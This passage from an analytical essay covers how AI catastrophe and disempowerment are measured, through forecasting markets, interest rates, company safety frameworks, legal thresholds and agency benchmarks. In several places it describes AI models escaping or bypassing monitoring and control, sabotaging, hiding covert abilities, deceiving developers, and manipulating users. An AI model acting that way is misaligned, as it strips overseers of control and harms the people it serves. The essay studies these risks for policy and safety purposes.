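| Singularia: AI systems rule like "benevolent gods" | 20% | 38% | 19% | 1 |
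| Paperclipalypse: AI causes human extinction | 16.5% | 7% | 30% | 0 |

With these values, the expected loss is about 60 percent on Metaculus, 40 percent in the first Manifold market and 60 percent in the second. Traders in the second Manifold market thought extinction almost twice as likely as Metaculus forecasters did, but the expected losses are about the same because the Metaculus forecasters thought dystopia more likely. Someone who cares a great deal about self-government might lower the value of Singularia to 0.5, which would raise the losses to about 70, 59 and 70 percent.

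The five worlds also don't clearly cover a future in which AI systems take control and treat people with indifference but don't kill them. That future isn't Singularia, and it differs from AI-Dystopia, in which a small human elite benefits. It might count as Paperclipalypse on Manifold, where the label includes outcomes "similar" to extinction. One trader asked how to classify a world with several AI gods, only some of them benevolent.

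Metaculus plans to resolve its question in 2050. Aaronson and Barak point out that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another, so a pleasant 2050 might still lead to extinction. The first Manifold market leaves the decision to the site's moderators in 2150, and according to its description, both dates are "too late for profit-seeking bets". The creator of the second market planned to use its own probabilities as a guide when resolving it, unless they seemed mistaken or manipulated, so its traders may do best by predicting each other's bets.

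### Forecasts of what other people will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the event to score them. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-run questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which 1,284 people made forecasts on ten tasks whose answers the researchers could check. People rewarded for matching others were more accurate than those who received no reward, and nearly as accurate as those rewarded for being correct. According to the review, the set-up differed from pure reciprocal scoring. A second study covered outcomes that nobody could observe, so it showed how to use the method but not whether it works.

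*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes paying each trader according to a later trader's report. This encourages honesty if the later trader has enough independent information to stand in for the truth. For a question about extinction, that information might be new evidence about AI. For a question about value, the later trader may share the other traders' moral blind spots, which more evidence about AI wouldn't correct.

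Another approach is to let a panel decide later. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions so that a "resolution council" can make a subjective judgment. This gives forecasters a definite event to predict, but that event is the council's opinion. A forecaster who expects the council's members to care only about human welfare should predict on that basis, even if the forecaster thinks the suffering of AI systems matters just as much.

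A forecast of opinions is easy to mistake for a probability, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2025. It had asked its expert panel what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, when asked at the end of 2030 which best matched what had happened. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticized the question, and by December 2 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

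Two experts could both answer 23 percent but disagree about the chance of rapid progress. One might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of panelists to call it rapid. The other might see a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that every panelist calls it rapid. The original critic gave a similar example in which all volcanologists will know whether a volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely might predict that 100 percent of them will say it erupted, while someone who thinks it is 49 percent likely might predict 0 percent.

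A co-author of the report defended the question as a way to reward people for forecasts that are hard to score. The defense has some merit, because the share equals the probability if panelists give the average share they expect and everyone will eventually agree. But panelists may give the most likely share instead, and they may never agree. Using the 23 percent to weight the panel's scenarios, for example to estimate the risk under moderate progress, therefore requires both assumptions. A commenter on forum user titotal's explanation of the error noted that it affected one of 18 questions.

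The assumption of eventual agreement is even less safe for questions about value. Suppose forecasters predict that 70 percent of a panel in 2100 will call the world a success. They might see a 70 percent chance of a future that everybody likes, or be certain of a future that 30 percent of people consider a moral disaster. To tell these apart, the organizers would have to ask forecasters for the probability of each possible result of the vote, and ask panelists today to judge descriptions of the same futures.

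### Near-term bets

Forecasters can also bet on events that come soon enough to check. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* recommends markets on close calls, such as nuclear and biotech accidents. These happen repeatedly, so bettors who are too optimistic or too pessimistic both lose money. With AI, a close call might be a system that escapes its developers' control before they stop it. But a gradual loss of human influence might never produce a close call.

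Economic growth is easier to measure. In August 2026, MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, they break even if the chance is 20 percent. But in a boom that large, they might already be rich. If a dollar were worth half as much to them, they would break even at a 33 percent chance.

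Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that has a clear answer but deliberately ignores whether growth is good for people. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Goods that misaligned AI systems make for their own purposes count as output. Karnofsky could therefore win because everyone got rich, because the economy collapsed, or because AI systems built a vast economy that gave people nothing. Karnofsky trusts Caplan to judge the bet, which is easier when they need to agree only on the size of the economy.

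Near-term questions also leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reported this for the 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants.

### Interest rates as a signal

Investors who expect extinction don't need to collect on a bet. They can save less and spend more now, which forces borrowers to offer higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, can therefore help to forecast advanced AI. In the simplest version of their model:

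r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now, which includes the chance that they won't be alive later, and σ measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

A 20 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, is about 2.2 percent a year and would raise the real interest rate from 2 to 4.2 percent. An extra 2.2 points of growth would have the same effect. Rates could therefore rise because investors fear extinction or because they hope for great wealth, and these outcomes are at opposite ends of a value metric. In their original post from January 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that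 either powerful AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

Chow and colleagues defined unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction, so their argument doesn't cover disempowerment with survivors. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that the prospect of disempowerment would also raise interest rates, because people would hurry to spend their money. But rates might not rise, depending on what happens to people's income and savings.

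| What investors expect under AI rule | Likely effect on real interest rates |
|---|---|
| People keep their savings and become much richer | Rise |
| AI systems take people's savings | Rise |
| People become poorer, but their bonds still pay | Fall |
| People live as before but have no political power | Little or none |

In the third case, savings would be especially valuable because people would need them. If investors expected consumption to shrink by 3 percent a year, the formula would give a real interest rate of −2 percent. The fourth case could be a terrible loss on a value metric without changing any bond price.

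Markets seem to react to AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release corresponds to a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or about 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. But extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so rich that nobody lacks anything.

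Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which growth is good but its benefits are uneven. AI might enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to fall behind and therefore save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca with a model of this kind, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that a similar fear of losing economic position could instead raise rates well before any breakthrough, as households competed to build up wealth before AI replaced their labor. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also reports movements in both directions, with yields rising around releases of models that anyone could download and falling around releases of models that developers kept to themselves.

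Investors' fear of extinction can be separated from their other beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi point out that extinction would make all payments due in a given year worthless, so the relative price of two payments due that year depends only on futures in which money still matters. In principle, a claim on workers' future wages could therefore reveal more about disempowerment than a bond does, if investors could compare its price with that of a claim on company profits. But even a sharp fall in the price of the wage claim would show only that investors expected human work to lose value. They might not expect disempowerment, because people without wages might still be able to vote.

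## Safety tests and legal thresholds for catastrophe

AI companies and regulators have to decide whether a new model is safe to release before anyone knows whether forecasts of catastrophe were right. They test what the model can do and compare the results with thresholds that determine when the company needs stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds are meant to prevent deaths and financial damage. A company could comply with all of them and still release a model that helps a small group take permanent power.

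### Deaths, dollars and capability levels

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds. One covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. A third covers misaligned AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that dramatically speeds up research. The policy gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk but does not specify a number of deaths. For new weapons, a footnote specifies consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

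OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses capability levels and refers to severe harm, but it sets no minimum death toll.

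California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no threshold for casualties or damage. Companies that sign it must assess four risks and define their own risk tiers.

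| Framework or law | What the thresholds or rules cover | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No general figure; COVID-19 or worse for new weapons |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Severe", with no figure |
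| SB 53 | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, evasion of control | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU code | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | No figure |

Company frameworks and laws overlap partly because the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. Death thresholds for a catastrophe still vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, 16 million times SB 53's threshold.

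California's definition also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a model contributed to 100 separate incidents that each killed 40 people, the 4,000 deaths would not meet the definition unless property damage in one of the incidents exceeded $1 billion. A gradual loss of influence would not meet it either, because it is not a single incident and may cause no deaths.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company complies with the new laws, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework requires at least 40 times as many casualties or 200 times as much damage. OpenAI describes its own, higher threshold as a way to give the worst risks the attention they deserve.

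### Loss of control, manipulation and power

The EU code applies to some losses that don't involve deaths. One of the four risks it covers is that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Another is large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. Companies must also report serious incidents, which under EU law include violations of fundamental rights as well as deaths.

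OpenAI's compliance document adopts both categories but describes capability tiers for only one of them, loss of control. A model in the highest of the three tiers outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and people monitoring it can't reliably tell whether it is evading their control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement. It thinks companies may best address manipulation, the other category, by monitoring models after release.

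Control over a model is also narrower than influence over the future. Officials might be able to shut down every AI system in the country but never dare to, because the economy would collapse. They would formally still control the models, even though AI systems made most of the important decisions.

Gradual disempowerment would be hard to include in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment could meet the last condition, since people might have no way to regain their influence. But it would be hard to measure, and it wouldn't count as severe if nobody died and the economy grew. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its criteria. It argued that many of them need society-wide solutions,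 and it continued to ban the use of its products to manipulate political views.

OpenAI's stated aims are much wider than its definition of severe harm. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI called for AI that preserves individual agency, freedom and "humanity's control over its own future". It gave this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for lost agency or freedom. That could change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

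A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation when it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The threshold therefore depends on what Google DeepMind considers severe.

Safety thresholds address concentration of power mostly indirectly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research exists partly because rapid progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". For companies that reach it, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to prevent even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, from using the models to cause catastrophic harm. Such controls could make it harder for a company's own leaders to stage a coup. However, they are only a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone.

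### From a test score to lost value

A dangerous-capability test is several steps removed from any of these losses. The score is evidence of what a model can do, and that capability affects the chance that someone, or the model itself, will cause a disaster. The disaster may kill people, and those deaths may or may not do lasting damage to the future.

The step from a model's test score to its actual ability has the best evidence. Testers can give a model better tools or remove its tendency to refuse, then see whether it does better. But OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to improve the model's performance. It also warns that its automated tests measure proxies, so a model can pass them without having reached the threshold. Models may also hide what they can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that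 models have stronger covert abilities, and notice more often that they are being tested, than Anthropic believes.

Whether a model's dangerous abilities lead to disaster depends on people as well as the model. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was its first to reach a Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding doesn't include a probability of a catastrophic attack. To estimate one, we would need to know who can get access to the model, how many of them want to do serious damage, how well the safeguards work and how quickly defenders repair the flaws. Companies can test safeguards by hiring people to break them, and laboratory studies can compare novices with and without AI help, but neither method can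 measure how many people would attempt an attack.

In its report, Anthropic tries to cover this step for misaligned AI with a chain of claims about how likely misalignment is and whether the company would contain it. Anthropic considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely", and thinks it "somewhat likely" that the resulting catastrophic harm would be mitigated. If "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that such misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated is at most 0.4 percent when "very unlikely" means 1 percent, and at most 2 percent when it means 5 percent. Two readers who accept the whole argument could therefore reach upper bounds that differ by a factor of five.

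Estimates of the death toll can draw on records of past pandemics and wars, and on forecasts such as the expert panel's 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. No such record exists for an AI takeover. The final step, from deaths to lost value, also requires judgments about recovery and about what the future was worth, which no test of a model can provide.

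The steps matter because a death toll can be a poor measure of the value at stake. The table compares two hypothetical AI models, one that helps terrorists make a pathogen and one that helps a general stage a coup.

| | Pathogen | Coup |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 1% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 5 |
| Chance that the damage is permanent | 0.1% | 20% |
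| Share of future value lost if permanent | 100% | 50% |
| Expected loss of future value | 0.001% | 0.05% |

The first model causes 20,000 times as many expected deaths, but the second destroys 50 times as much of the future's expected value. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would give priority to the pathogen, while someone who cares about the long-run future would want tests for the coup, which kills too few people to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework currently has no threshold for helping someone seize a government, although a model good at hacking military systems could reach its cybersecurity threshold.

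A dangerous capability can lead to loss of control without causing any deaths. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could bypass the systems that restrict and monitor it, which would undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. A cybersecurity score is therefore also evidence about loss of control, but we would still need to know whether the model would try to escape and what it would do afterwards.

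### Measuring agency and wellbeing

Researchers have also tried to measure harm to people's agency directly. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues tested 20 AI models on six behaviors, using 500 simulated user requests per behavior. The behaviors were asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping appropriate social boundaries. Another AI model graded the replies.

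Support for human agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models had the best total scores but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. Someone worried mainly about AI changing what people want might therefore rank the models very differently from someone worried about people forgetting how to do things for themselves.

The benchmark is useful for comparing assistants, but it can't predict whether a society will keep its influence. An assistant might encourage every user to learn programming while employers stop hiring programmers, or leave every personal decision to the user while governments automate public decisions. Gradual disempowerment comes largely from institutions needing people less, and simulated conversations don't include institutions.

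*Who's in Charge?* (2026) has the advantage of using real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, used AI to analyze about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their values.

| Possible effect | Severe cases |
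|---|---|
| Distorted picture of reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. These rates are for the potential to disempower people, since researchers usually couldn't see what users did after closing the chat. If people had 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 severe cases of the first kind daily.

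The most worrying result for society may be that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than others. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse, and competitors might feel pressure to do the same. Among conversations that users had rated, potentially disempowering ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

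We still can't tell from rates for individual conversations what happens when millions of people receive the same influence. Suppose 60 percent of voters use one assistant, and it persuades 2 percent of them to switch candidates. If they all switch from the leader to the runner-up, a 51–49 lead becomes a 49.8–50.2 defeat. If equal numbers switch in each direction, the leader still wins 51–49. The rate of influence per user is the same in both cases, so researchers studying individual conversations would need to record the direction as well.

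Tests of wellbeing have a similar gap. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, published in 2025, asks models 1,229 questions across seven areas, including health, relationships, finances, character, meaning and faith. The best of the 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100. The total is a geometric mean, so a low score in one area lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model with 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh would get about 77, compared with an ordinary average of 81. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that the value of a civilization may be a product of several factors. But the benchmark measures whether a model's answers fit a particular idea of flourishing, and someone who gives no weight to faith would want it scored differently.

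A 2025 randomized trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI came closer to measuring what happens to people. It followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Heavier daily users were lonelier, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and had less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Four weeks is also too short to find out whether AI changes friendships across a country.

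Researchers could connect any of these results to effects on society by comparing regions or organizations that adopt different assistants and tracking indicators such as people's skills and how much votes influence decisions. They would need years of data, and by then the tested models would be long out of date.

### Safetywashing

A benchmark can also have "safety" in its name but mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each model a single general capability score, based on the main pattern of differences between models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They then calculated how closely the models' rankings on that score matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

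Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. For example, the correlations were around 0.8 for well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these tests and present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Scores on other benchmarks, including some for bias and sycophancy, did not reliably improve as models became more capable. More capable models looked less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

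A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, people benefit whatever the cause. The study mainly criticizes research priorities, because models will probably improve on such a benchmark even if nobody works on safety. The correlation isn't a flaw in a dangerous-capability test either, since that kind of test is meant to measure what a model can do. But it does make a rising score misleading when a company reports that score as evidence that its models are more likely to behave well.

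Later results suggest that better tests can separate safety from capability. The *MASK* benchmark (2025), by some of the same researchers, first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Sturgeon and colleagues found that support for human agency did not consistently rise with capability either. Neither study repeated the full 2024 analysis on newer safety benchmarks, so they don't show how often such benchmarks still mostly measure capability. They do suggest that harms to agency won't disappear just because models become more capable.

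### The case for narrow thresholds

Narrow thresholds are easier to apply because a court can count deaths and estimate property damage without deciding what makes a future valuable. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for instance when a large developer doesn't follow its own published safety framework. A law against reducing the expected value of the future would be almost impossible to enforce, and a government could use it to suppress anything its leaders disliked. People with different moral views can also agree to prevent pandemics even if they disagree about whether an AI-run economy is a disaster.

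Capability thresholds can trigger action before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached a Critical level, it would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Its designation of Astra brought stronger safeguards, and Constantin reported that the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 percent. A company is more likely to accept burdens like that when it has a definite finding to respond to.

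Anthropic's difficulty in defining a threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a broader one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold then in force, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its new policy that month referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic had to clarify that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in a year.

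Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but an outside inspector could check a count of deaths much more easily than an expectation about future models.

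Safeguards tied to narrow thresholds may also prevent harms that the thresholds don't count. Better security makes it harder for a dictator to steal a model, and monitoring for sabotage could prevent a bloodless takeover as well as a violent one. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI doesn't require any deaths, because it applies when sabotage could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. SB 53 similarly requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the law again defines that risk by 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

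These benefits are largest where death and disempowerment have the same causes, such as a stolen or misaligned model. They are smaller where a legitimate government or company uses a well-behaved AI system to make itself impossible to remove. Regulators could address part of that danger without agreeing on the value of the future, by checking whether any one person can secretly change a powerful model's instructions, who can read the logs, and whether the chief executive is subject to the same restrictions as everyone else.
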